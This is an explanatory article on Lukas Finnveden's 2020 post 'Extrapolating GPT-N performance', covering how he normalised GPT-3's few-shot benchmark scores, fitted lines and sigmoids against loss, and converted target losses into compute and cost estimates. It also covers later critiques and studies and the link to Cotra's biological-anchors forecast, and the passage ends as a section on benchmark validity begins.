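# Lukas Finnveden's "Extrapolating GPT-N performance": forecasting language models from benchmark curves

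## GPT-3's test results and the question the post asked

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. The company OpenAI built it and published it in 2020. It was over 100 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), from Stanford University, reports that the larger model could do tasks it had no specific training for after a few examples or none, which GPT-2 mostly could not. OpenAI also trained seven smaller models with the same design and gave all eight the same tests.

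Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, used those eight sets of scores to make a forecast. He posted it in December 2020 as *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites that host much of the debate on AI risk. "GPT-N" stands for whatever larger models might follow GPT-3. Finnveden wanted to know how far developers would have to scale up such models before the models did nearly as well as possible on the tests that already existed, and roughly what that would cost. He thought the test scores might also help answer the larger question of when AI will transform society.

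The essayist Gwern Branwen recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that most readers first saw the GPT-3 paper as reporting moderate gains in scores at colossal expense. But moderate gains can still be informative if they lie on a steady trend, because the trend can be extrapolated. Finnveden revisited his answer in two later posts. On 6 April 2022, in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), he added the scores of PaLM, a Google model about three times the size of GPT-3, and on 30 May 2023 he added PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in a third post. Finnveden (2023) later gathered the three posts into a series and recommended the first for the reasoning and the last for the most complete graphs. Others studied the same problem with different tests, including Epoch AI in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023).

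### Tokens, loss and few-shot testing

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is usually a word or part of one, and averages about 0.7 words in GPT-3's encoding. The model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the model's size is the number of parameters. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a real text. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. Researchers measure the computation this takes in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

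Loss (short for cross-entropy loss) measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Developers measure it on text held out of the training data. The fourth of OpenAI's eight models, which is about as big as GPT-2, has a loss of roughly 2.2, the same as if it chose blindly among nine equally likely tokens every time. No model can reach zero loss, because people's next words are never fully predictable. The reducible loss is the part that a better model could still remove.

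A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its size, training data or compute. OpenAI published a set of them in January 2020. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by roughly the same percentage. GPT-3 was partly a test of this claim. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, found that the trend held over another hundredfold increase in compute, with at most a slight departure.

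A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but not how many trivia questions a model with that loss will get right. Predicting that requires scores from models of several sizes on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions.

In 2020 the usual way to do well on a benchmark was to fine-tune a model, training it further on thousands of labelled examples of that task. Brown and colleagues concentrated on few-shot testing instead. They put worked examples into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, followed by one unanswered question, and did not change the model's parameters. On multiple-choice tests they took the option the model rated most probable as its answer. In arithmetic the model had to produce the exact number. They also ran the tests with one example and with none, but Finnveden used the few-shot scores. He would not have been much impressed by a fine-tuned model reaching human level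 on any one of these benchmarks, since a model can often exploit statistical quirks in a dataset. Such quirks are harder to pick up from 100 examples or fewer, and he would have been much more impressed by a single model that did well on nearly all the tests.

### Eight models and eleven kinds of test

The eight models have 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each of the first six steps multiplies the size by between 1.7 and 2.8, but the last multiplies it by more than thirteen. This leaves no measurements between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, the range closest to the larger models Finnveden wanted to forecast. OpenAI trained every model on 300 billion tokens, about 210 billion words, mostly from filtered web pages, with books and Wikipedia added. This was far more text than the small models needed for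 an efficient use of compute, which is one reason Finnveden fitted his curves to loss rather than size.

Brown and colleagues sort the tests into nine groups in the body of their paper but plot eleven groups in the appendix, and Finnveden used the eleven.

| Category | Number of tests | The model's task | One few-shot result for GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 6 | Translate between English and French, German or Romanian | French to English: 39.2 BLEU |
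| Question answering | 3 | Answer factual questions from memory | TriviaQA: 71.2% |
| Reading comprehension | 6 | Answer questions about a given passage | RACE-h (school English exams): 46.8% |
| Cloze and completion | 3 | Supply the last word of a passage, or choose its ending | LAMBADA: 86.4% |
| Winograd-style | 2 | Work out which noun a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande: 77.7% |
| Common sense reasoning | 4 | Answer questions on everyday physics and school science | ARC Challenge: 51.5% |
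| SuperGLUE | 8 | Complete a standard suite of mixed language tasks | Average: 71.8% |
| ANLI | 3 | Judge whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither | Round 1: 36.8% |
| Arithmetic | 10 | Solve short sums | Three-digit addition: 80% |
| Scramble | 5 | Restore a word with jumbled or added characters | Rotated letters: 37.9% |
| SAT analogies | 1 | Find the pair of words related in the same way as a given pair | 65.2% |

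Finnveden's notes give sample questions. In one from WinoGrande, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, "so he had less time to get ready for school", and the model has to say who "he" is. One from PIQA, a common sense test, asks whether to find something lost on the carpet by putting a solid seal or a hair net over the end of a vacuum cleaner. The hair net is right because the seal would stop the suction. DROP, a reading test, often requires a little calculation. One of its passages says that a painting with a high estimate of $12 million sold for $16.3 million, and the model must give the difference.

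ANLI (Adversarial Natural Language Inference) is designed to be hard. In each of three rounds, its makers trained a model on the questions from earlier rounds, then paid people to write new ones that would fool it. Guessing among the three possible answers scores about 33%, and the seven smaller models all stay near that level. OpenAI created the arithmetic and scramble tests to present tasks that a model would rarely have encountered in its training text.

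Some test material got into that text because of a bug in OpenAI's filter. Retraining would have cost too much, so Brown and colleagues rescored the models on cleaned versions of the benchmarks. Most scores barely changed. Brown and colleagues flagged two sets of results: PIQA, where the score fell by 3 percentage points, and the original Winograd set, where it fell by 2.6%. Changes of that size in two of some fifty tests have little effect on an average over eleven categories.

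### Putting the scores on one scale

Raw percentages from different tests are hard to compare because guessing earns more on some tests than on others. In one part of SuperGLUE, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 got 49.4%, no better than random guessing. On two-digit multiplication it got 29.2%, and nearly all of that reflects some ability, since a random guess is almost never right.

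To make up for this, Finnveden normalised the scores. He first subtracted what a model would get by answering at random, or by always giving the most common answer. He then divided the remainder by the distance from that guessing score to the best score he assumed anyone could reach:

normalised score = (score − guessing score) ÷ (assumed maximum − guessing score)

On this scale, random guessing scores 0 and the assumed best possible result scores 1. Where a human score was available, Finnveden set the maximum about 5% above it.

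WinoGrande makes a convenient example. Each question has two candidate answers, so guessing earns 50%. Reported human performance is 94.0%. If "about 5% above" means five percentage points, the assumed maximum is 99%; that figure is an assumption in two ways, as a reading of Finnveden's rule and because the rule itself is a guess. GPT-3's 77.7% then becomes

(77.7 − 50) ÷ (99 − 50) = 27.7 ÷ 49 ≈ 0.57

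The smallest of the eight models got 51.3%, which normalises to about 0.03. This near-zero score is surely a more accurate measure of its ability than the raw score, which is two thirds of the large model's.

In HellaSwag, the model picks the best of four endings to a short story or set of instructions. GPT-3's raw score of 79.3% is almost the same as on WinoGrande, but it represents a larger gain over guessing, which earns only 25% with four options. People score 95.6%, and adding five points to that would exceed 100%, so the maximum is assumed to be 100%. This gives GPT-3 a normalized score of 0.72.

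The choice of maximum matters just as much, especially at the top of the scale, where the forecast is aimed. On the assumptions above, a person of average skill at WinoGrande scores 0.90, so a model that matched people on the test would still appear to have a tenth of the way to go. If Finnveden had set the maximum at human level, GPT-3 would score 0.63 instead of 0.57.

Finnveden had the most trouble normalising the translation scores. The usual measure, BLEU, scores the overlap in words and short phrases between a machine's translation and a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. A sentence has many good translations, so even an excellent translator scores well below 100, and Finnveden found no good data on the practical maximum. He chose 55, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his words. The best purpose-built system that Brown and colleagues list for English to French had reached 45.6. GPT-3's score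 of 39.2 from French into English becomes 0.71 with a maximum of 55, but would be 0.87 with a maximum of 45. Finnveden called the whole normalisation "quite rough", which seems fair for translation. The main correction for multiple-choice tests, removing the score expected from guessing, has a stronger justification.

### Why he averaged categories

OpenAI had already plotted mean accuracy on 42 benchmarks against model size. Brown and colleagues warned against leaning on this curve, since they did not regard the aggregate as a "rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself". With few-shot testing, the curve climbs steadily and then steepens towards GPT-3, which a forecaster might well read as a sign that progress was speeding up.

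Much of the steepening comes from arithmetic. On two-digit addition, the five smallest models all score below 10%, and the next three score 11.9%, 55.5% and 100%. Accuracy on harder sums rises only at larger model sizes. The 13-billion-parameter model solves fewer than 10% of three-digit additions, while GPT-3 solves 80%. The average across all ten arithmetic tests rises from under 20% for the 13-billion-parameter model to about 49% for GPT-3.

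OpenAI had written ten arithmetic tests, compared with about 4.5 tests in the average category, so a flat average over benchmarks counts arithmetic ten times. A 30-point rise in arithmetic raises the mean of 42 benchmarks by about seven points. Arithmetic has this weight because OpenAI tested addition and subtraction separately for two, three, four and five digits, not because its importance justifies it.

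Finnveden therefore averaged within each category first and then took the mean of the eleven results. With this method, the same 30-point rise adds less than three points to the overall average. He thought this better but "hardly ideal", because equal weighting means, for example, that the SAT analogies, a single set of 374 questions, count as much as the eight SuperGLUE tests together. The resulting average, a black line in his graphs, still bends upwards at GPT-3, though much less sharply than OpenAI's.

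## Reading test scores off the loss

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden plotted test scores against loss because model size gave a misleading picture of what scaling achieves. OpenAI trained every model on the same amount of text, which came to 2,400 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 1.7 for GPT-3. By the scaling laws of 2020, that amount of text was only just enough for GPT-3 to use compute efficiently.

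The small models were trained on more text than was efficient for their size, so they performed better than efficiently trained models of the same size. A trend line through the eight points therefore starts too high and rises too slowly, and extending it underestimates what a larger model can gain. Plotting scores against loss removes this distortion, because the extra data lowered the small models' loss as well as raising their scores.

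### Equal loss, equal ability

This method relies on the large assumption that two models with the same loss do equally well on tests, however they reached that loss. A small model trained on a great deal of text may predict the next token as well as a large model trained on much less. If one of the two were systematically better at answering questions, Finnveden's procedure would fail. He was "quite happy" to assume that neither was, since he thought lower loss was an excellent predictor of test performance, and he hoped that small deviations on single benchmarks would average out. He did not assume that all tasks improve at the same rate.

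The GPT-3 results cannot test the assumption because no two models of different sizes reached the same loss.

Finnveden put the loss on a logarithmic scale. Under a scaling law of the form L = a × C^(−b), where L is loss and C is compute, log L falls in a straight line as log C rises. Equal steps along his axis therefore represent equal multiples of compute, so he could later relabel the axis in compute without changing the shape of any curve. This scaling law cannot hold forever, because loss has a floor. Finnveden thought that if the loss began to level off, test scores would keep improving with compute roughly as before. He expected the steadiest relation to be between the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor, and the errors that a better model could still avoid.

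### What the plots showed

Scores in most of the eleven categories looked close to a straight line when plotted against log loss. They also rose at similar rates, from similar starting points to similar end points, which surprised Finnveden because the tasks are so different. He attributed part of the similarity to selection, since researchers keep benchmarks that are neither hopeless nor trivial for current models, so the tests in use tend to be similarly difficult.

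Arithmetic, word scrambling and ANLI did not fit the pattern. Their scores stay flat over most of the range and then rise, though on ANLI only the full-sized GPT-3 improves. Finnveden attributed the poor ANLI scores to the benchmark's adversarial questions. He regarded arithmetic and scrambling as narrow tasks with a trick that applies to nearly every question, so scores rise quickly once a model begins to learn it.

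Gwern Branwen thought the cause was GPT-3's use of byte-pair encoding, which merges common strings of characters into single tokens. A number may arrive as one token or as several uneven pieces, and the model never receives the digits directly. To add two numbers or unscramble a word, it must first have memorised the spellings of many tokens. Branwen predicted that if developers wrote numbers out digit by digit, or trained models on single characters, the curves would be much smoother and that much smaller models would match GPT-3.

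If Finnveden's explanation is right, other narrow skills may also appear abruptly, whereas Branwen's implies that abrupt gains should mostly be limited to tasks that depend on spelling and digits. Either way, the late jumps are poor evidence that models were about to improve suddenly at everything, and the other eight categories did not accelerate in this way.

### A straight line and a sigmoid

Finnveden expected every category to follow some kind of S-curve in the end. A model starts at the level of guessing, improves faster and faster as it picks up useful rules of thumb, then slowly approaches the best possible score. He fitted two simpler shapes to the points he had. One was a straight line against log loss. The other was a sigmoid running from 0% to 100% and steepest at 50%, which can be written as

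s = 1 ÷ (1 + (L ÷ L₅₀)^k)

Here s is the normalised score, L is the loss, L₅₀ is the loss at which the model scores 50%, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. Only L₅₀ and k have to be estimated from the data. Near the top of the curve, the remaining error, 1 − s, is approximately (L ÷ L₅₀)^k, so each 1% cut in loss removes about k% of the remaining errors. This is a power law, like the relation between loss and compute, and Finnveden gave a similar argument for expecting scores to approach their maximum this way.

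Finnveden left arithmetic, scrambling and ANLI out of the straight-line extrapolations because their results clearly didn't follow straight lines. He left only ANLI out of the sigmoid extrapolations, because it had a single rising point, which gives almost nothing to fit.

It is hard to estimate from the data where a more general S-curve should bend, because points on the lower part of the curve contain very little information about the upper part. Suppose the maximum is an unknown M instead of 100%. Well below the midpoint, the formula reduces to s ≈ M × (L₅₀ ÷ L)^k. If M doubles and L₅₀ moves so that L₅₀^k halves, the predicted scores hardly change. A curve that will level off at 40% and one that will level off at 80% can therefore look nearly the same at first, and a little noise hides the difference. Only points past the bend can distinguish them, and Finnveden did not have many. He fixed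 the maximum at 100% instead, so the sigmoid depends on the maximum he had assumed for each test when normalising the scores.

The choice between a line and a sigmoid matters little at first but a great deal as scores approach the maximum. The table illustrates this with a line and a sigmoid that pass through 50% with the same slope, where the line gains 25 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. It shows how many tenfold increases each needs to get from 50% to a higher score.

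| Target score | Straight line | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 4.6 |

Finnveden thought the straight lines would be too optimistic about scores above 90%, because progress would probably slow before then, though he would not have been shocked if they held until 90%. He preferred the sigmoids as a median guess but suspected they were slightly pessimistic, because a sigmoid starts to flatten at 50%, while the plotted trends still looked straight and might stay straight until 80% or 90%. He called this "really just speculation".

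### Caballero's broken power laws

Ethan Caballero, a researcher at the Mila institute in Montreal, objected in 2023 that sigmoids do not extrapolate neural networks' performance accurately. He recommended a formula that he and his co-authors had published the year before. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, start from a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and let the line bend at one or more "breaks". With one break the formula is

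y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x ÷ d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The quantity y is a measure of performance such as the error rate, and x is whatever the developer scales up. c₀ sets the slope before the break, and c₀ + c₁ sets it after. The break comes at x = d, f determines how gradual it is, and a is the limit that y approaches. With enough breaks, such a formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for it. A better test is to fit the formula to results from small models and use it to predict the results of larger ones. On a set of language tasks, Caballero and colleagues' formula gave the best extrapolation 75% of the time, while each of four other formulas did so at most 10% of the time.

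One of those rivals includes Finnveden's sigmoid as a special case, and that rival came first on none of the language tasks, which supports Caballero's objection. But a formula with a single break has six constants, and Finnveden had only eight models from GPT-3's family. He told Caballero that his points were much too noisy to extend a line from the last few. As a practical compromise, he suggested fitting a separate power law to the points above about 50%. This assumes that a model's early progress, just above guessing, doesn't help predict how quickly it later approaches the maximum, which he found plausible.

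Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) later compared the two formulas in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, and neither was clearly better. They gave both formulas the true loss, so the comparison tested only the step from loss to accuracy. The sigmoid (with adjustable top and bottom) had the smaller average error on six of ten standard benchmarks, including WinoGrande and both ARC tests, and the broken power law had the smaller error on the other four, including HellaSwag and PIQA. A small neural network they had trained on other models' learning curves beat both. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the sigmoid. Most of that advantage came from using each model's own earlier scores, which neither formula does.

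### Can past gains predict the next gain?

A more basic doubt is whether progress on a task is regular enough to follow any curve. In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), Alyssa Vance compared models of three sizes to see whether the tasks that improved most between the small and medium models also improved most between the medium and large ones. For PaLM, with versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, a task's first gain accounted for about 4% of the variation in its second. She also found no pattern with DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models on large collections of varied tasks.

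Vance had expected some tasks to be easy and improve quickly both times, which would make the correlation positive. Random noise would push it towards negative. If the medium model happens to score two points too high on a task, the first gain is two points too large and the second is two points too small. She thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel every time. One commenter replied that a correlation near zero is evidence of some real signal, since pure noise would have made it negative.

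Branwen objected that each comparison rests on a handful of models, however many tasks it includes. Percentages also compress differences near 0% and 100%, and every task has its own sampling error. Vance reran the Gopher numbers on a scale that stretches out both ends, and the correlation was still zero. Other commenters pointed out that smooth S-curves could produce her result without much noise. If tasks start improving at different model sizes and then improve quickly, a task that has just made a large gain may have little room left to improve, while one that has not yet improved may be about to. Gopher's two larger versions differ in size by a factor of 40, enough to skip most of a steep rise.

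All this is a serious problem for forecasting one particular skill. It matters less for Finnveden's average because independent errors partly cancel, so averaging 30 equally noisy tasks cuts the noise by a factor of about 5.5. *EdgeBench* (2026) shows the benefit of averaging in a different setting, where AI agents improve over hours of practice on a task. S-curves fitted single tasks poorly but fitted averages steadily better as more tasks were included, up to 134.

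Finnveden's category curves fall between the two cases. The SAT analogies curve is based on a single test of 374 questions, and the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points at GPT-3's score. His overall average is considerably more reliable than any single category curve.

### When loss does predict scores

Averaging doesn't help if loss is a poor predictor of test scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how scores changed as loss fell. On 18 of them, or 39%, the scores closely followed a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. On the other 28, they got worse, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or rose suddenly. The 39% figure somewhat understates how often Finnveden's method could work, because the paper counts a sudden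 S-shaped rise as irregular, and his sigmoid could fit some of those. Neither of his curves could fit a task on which larger models do worse.

They also found that the relation depends on which text they use to measure the loss. Models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, two large text collections, fall on the same HellaSwag curve when the loss is measured on C4. When it is measured on program code, the C4 models seem far better at HellaSwag for a given loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains much more code, and training on code lowers the loss on code without helping much with everyday stories.

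A larger experiment also found that training data was the main influence. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) took more than 6,000 checkpoints saved during training and compared their loss on ordinary text with their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Changing the training data shifted the relation between the two losses substantially, while changing the model's size, tokenizer or even basic architecture made little difference. Within one training set, the two losses followed a power law once the irreducible part of each was subtracted, much as Finnveden had expected for reducible loss and reducible error.

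However, loss on the correct answer changes more gradually than accuracy. One model never did better than chance on ARC Challenge, but its loss on the correct answers fell along the predicted curve. Flat accuracy, like that of the small GPT-3 models on arithmetic, can therefore hide real improvement.

Other work supports the same condition. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained two variants of the same architecture on the same data and found that their scores on several easy benchmarks followed a common trend against loss. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extends the result to models that are then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Across models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text, the loss before this stage closely predicted the score after it, with correlations between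 −0.93 and −0.99. This is close to a direct test of Finnveden's assumption, and the result supports it.

Loss is a much worse predictor of test scores across models from different developers. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on general web text. The ranking had an average correlation of only 0.36 with the models' results on six hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. Using measures of how well each model could follow an expert's written solution raised the correlation to 0.81.

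So the assumption was fairly safe for the eight GPT-3 models, which shared their training data and their tests. It is riskier for forecasts of another company's model, or of a future model trained on a different mixture of text. Extrapolation can go wrong even within a single training run. Patel and colleagues fitted curves to the early part of one run and predicted benchmark scores at a point 18 times further on. Predictions from loss missed by about 6 percentage points on average, no better than predictions made directly from the amount of training. On HellaSwag, the loss curve fitted the early scores well but missed the final one by 9 points.

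Some researchers don't use loss at all. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for thousands of finished models and fitted sigmoids to the best results at each level of training compute. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to older models also described newer ones, with the share of models below the curve within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On competition mathematics, newer models consistently scored above the curve at the same compute. These results are good evidence that a sigmoid describes how scores rise with scale, but weaker evidence for extrapolating with one as Finnveden did, because Zhang and colleagues tested their curves only within the range of compute that the older models already covered.

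## From loss to compute, money and human-level AI

The fitted curves turn a target score into a target loss. To find what that loss would cost, Finnveden turned to the laws that Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had published for OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Two of them could do the job. L(C) gives the lowest loss a developer can reach with compute C and unlimited text. L(N,D) gives the loss of a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens until it stops improving. Finnveden chose L(N,D):

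L(N,D) = [(N_c ÷ N)^(α_N ÷ α_D) + D_c ÷ D]^α_D

The constants are α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. The first term in the bracket shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the amount of training text grows, so a developer who increases only model size or only training text soon gains little. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the law to models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

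Training a model with N parameters for one pass over D tokens of text takes about 6ND FLOP. For every token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which agrees with the published figure.

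Finnveden then looked for the cheapest way to reach a given loss, meaning the N and D with the smallest product. In the solution, D grows in proportion to N^(α_N ÷ α_D), which is N^0.74, so the training cost grows as N^1.74. A model ten times the size needs 5.5 times as much text and 55 times as much compute. Putting this back into the law gives

N ≈ 1.35 × 10¹⁴ ÷ L^13.2 and D ≈ 4.24 × 10¹³ ÷ L^9.71

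and therefore a compute bill of roughly 3.4 × 10²⁸ ÷ L^22.9. With an exponent that large, each 1% cut in loss takes about a quarter more compute, and ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 10%.

### Two laws that cross

L(C) relates loss to compute directly, but it conflicts with the other law once models get big enough. Under L(C), loss falls as C^(−0.05) while the amount of text grows only as about C^0.26, so ten times the compute goes with roughly twice the text. The amount of text also limits how low the loss can go. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that text growing this slowly lets the loss fall no faster than about C^(−0.03). On a logarithmic plot, these are straight lines with different slopes, so they must meet. Past that point, L(C) predicts a lower loss than the amount of text allows.

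Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing near 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7, and warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. They conjectured that 1.7 might be close to the lowest loss a model can reach, where it has learned all the reliable information in text.

Finnveden preferred an explanation from a second OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan et al., 2020), which reported the same conflict in models trained on images. Henighan and colleagues suggested that small models need several passes over the data because they don't learn everything from the first, while larger models learn more from each pass. L(C) falls steeply because it includes this improvement. But no model can finish its training in less than one pass, so the improvement must eventually stop, and the compute needed should then follow L(N,D) with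 a single pass. Henighan and colleagues called this a plausible hypothesis but said they weren't certain. They also found that changing one exponent by 5% greatly shifts the point where the two trends cross.

GPT-3 gives some idea of the formulas' error before the crossing. For a loss of 1.8, close to GPT-3's, Finnveden's formulas give 58 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens and 5 × 10²² FLOP, about a sixth of the compute OpenAI actually used. Finnveden attributed the gap to GPT-3 being small enough to need more than one pass over the data, and thought his method was unlikely to underestimate the compute for larger models by more than the same factor. He also tried slightly different constants from elsewhere in Kaplan and colleagues' paper, which raised his final estimates two- to fivefold, and he treated that range as a minimum for their uncertainty.

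Training according to the scaling laws Finnveden used meant using too little text, which he could not have known at the time. DeepMind's Chinchilla law corrected this in 2022, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that following it cuts compute by a factor of about four for a model of PaLM's scale.

### The forecast and its price

Finnveden first concluded in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* that GPT-3 performed about as well as expected from the smaller models' results. Because the trend had neither broken nor sped up, he lowered his probability that it would stop suddenly and his probability that scaling alone would produce a big surprise.

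He then estimated that near-optimal scores on the benchmarks would take at least about three orders of magnitude more compute, costing around $1 billion at 2020 prices. He would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase were enough, but he thought a second hundredfold increase might be. If developers simply kept scaling up, he thought they would more likely than not reach near-optimal scores after an increase of five to six orders of magnitude, costing $100 billion to $1 trillion.

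These figures are based on a price of 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The table gives the figures recalculated from GPT-3's actual compute, along with the model size and amount of text that Finnveden's formulas imply for each budget.

| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Training FLOP | Cost | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 3 × 10²⁶ | $1.3 billion | 9 trillion | 6 trillion |
| 100,000 times | 3 × 10²⁸ | $130 billion | 130 trillion | 41 trillion |
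| 1,000,000 times | 3 × 10²⁹ | $1.3 trillion | 480 trillion | 110 trillion |

GPT-3 would cost $1.3 million at this price, so the arithmetic checks out. Finnveden was extrapolating a long way, since the model in the last row is about 300,000 times the size of the largest one Kaplan and colleagues used to fit the law. Their formula has no floor, so it gives losses of about 1.0 and 0.9 for the last two rows, far below the 1.7 they had suggested as a possible floor. Finnveden was therefore relying heavily on his guess that scores would keep improving with compute even if the loss levelled off.

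The supply of text was another possible limit. Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web pages, held slightly more than a trillion tokens by his estimate. Google's search index might contain 10 to 100 times as many words, though probably of lower quality. Forty million scanned books at 90,000 words each would add about 4 trillion words. All the speech on YouTube would add perhaps another trillion, and training on the video itself could supply far more data, though with less information per byte. He concluded that developers could find at least ten times as much text as Common Crawl held if there was enough economic interest, and that relying on poorer sources after that might make training up to ten times more expensive. The last two rows of the table require 40 to 110 times as much data as Common Crawl held, so the shortage would arise within the range he thought most likely.

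Better software, by contrast, would lower the estimate. Finnveden would not have been surprised by an efficiency gain of one or two orders of magnitude within five years. Weighing this against the data problem, he cut his estimate by about one order of magnitude, to $10–100 billion. Cheaper hardware over the next five to ten years would bring it down to about $1–10 billion, assuming a tenfold fall in the price of compute. Prices had fallen tenfold every three to four years over the previous four or five decades, but only once in the latest twelve years, so he was assuming a rate between the two.

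These adjustments determine whether any company could afford the training run. DeepMind was spending close to $1 billion a year, and Google had about $130 billion in cash. No company in 2020 could afford a trillion-dollar run, though several could pay for one at $1–10 billion.

Running the model would also cost money. At the time, OpenAI charged one cent for 250 tokens of GPT-3's output, and Finnveden assumed that the price would rise in proportion to model size. A model about 180 times as large would cost a cent per word, the same as paying someone $10 an hour to write 15 words a minute. He thought this could make it too expensive for many small, menial tasks unless running the model became at least ten times cheaper.

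### What such a model could do

Finnveden expected that developers would find it quite easy to adapt a model with near-optimal scores to customer service and telemarketing. He expected the same for personal assistance, such as booking appointments and sending routine emails, and for routine research help, such as finding citations, summarising papers and writing simple code. Some benchmarks bear directly on this work, which requires a system to interpret ambiguous text, recall facts and search a document for an answer. None of the benchmarks tested programming, but GPT-3 already wrote code well enough that he assumed programming ability would improve at a similar rate. Putting such systems to use could still take years.

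Finnveden did not think such a model could automate most human work or otherwise completely transform society, though he wanted people to prepare for the possibility. High scores would be weak evidence that it could make long-term plans, understand a particular person deeply or come up with new scientific ideas. His best guess was that it would remain much worse than people at many important tasks.

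### Cotra's parameter count

The list of jobs came from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI powerful enough to change society as a whole. Cotra guessed that models trained with methods close to those of 2020 could automate, or make far more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work people do. Finnveden also used her report to connect benchmark scores to when transformative AI might arrive.

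Cotra's central estimate of the human brain's computation was about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She multiplied this by ten because artificial networks are probably less efficient, then divided by about 30, based on how much computation existing networks do per parameter. This gave a distribution centred on 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly more than Finnveden's figure of 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the brain.

The amount of training depends on what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. For predicting text, this is a single token, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. For learning how to learn a new skill, it might be days, or roughly 100,000 times as long. In her model, longer horizons multiply the training compute but don't change the number of parameters, so her median estimates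 for training the same size of model range from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

If that is right, language benchmarks could show how large a model has to be for human-level work of any kind, even though they test only the shortest horizon. Finnveden's curves approached their maximum near Cotra's median, which falls within the table's range of 130 to 480 trillion parameters. He took this as "some evidence for the median being roughly right", but he was unsure whether horizon length was a coherent idea. The benchmarks also cover only a small part of what people can do in a moment, so matching people on them should be easier than matching people on every short task. On the other hand, some other method might reach that level with a much smaller model than a scaled-up GPT-3.

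The agreement on parameter count is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra's 80% interval runs from 3 × 10¹¹ to 10¹⁸ parameters, so many results would have fit it. Finnveden's figure also depends on how the Kaplan law divides compute between parameters and text. The two estimates disagree on compute. Finnveden's is five to six orders of magnitude above GPT-3's, and even Cotra's lowest median is 30 to 300 times his estimate.

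Other forecasters nevertheless treated the match as evidence. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter in February 2021, wrote that it moved him towards thinking those parameter counts were in the right range for human-like abilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI timelines, cited it in a March 2021 essay as support for the idea that GPT models would reach human level at about the size of a brain. In a LessWrong review, a reader called the post "my go-to reference when discussing performance scaling trends".

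Cotra's central forecast put human-level AI around the 2050s. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) describes that as no longer plausible, with most current estimates falling between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander judges her report's premises impressively accurate but its conclusion about twenty years too late. He mainly blames its estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute a task requires. Finnveden's forecast was vulnerable to the same error because he accounted for software gains only with a rough correction at the end.

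### Do benchmark scores predict useful work?

The most detailed criticism came from a natural language processing researcher who had worked on GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. In a long exchange under the post, the researcher questioned whether matching human performance on such tests means what it seems to.

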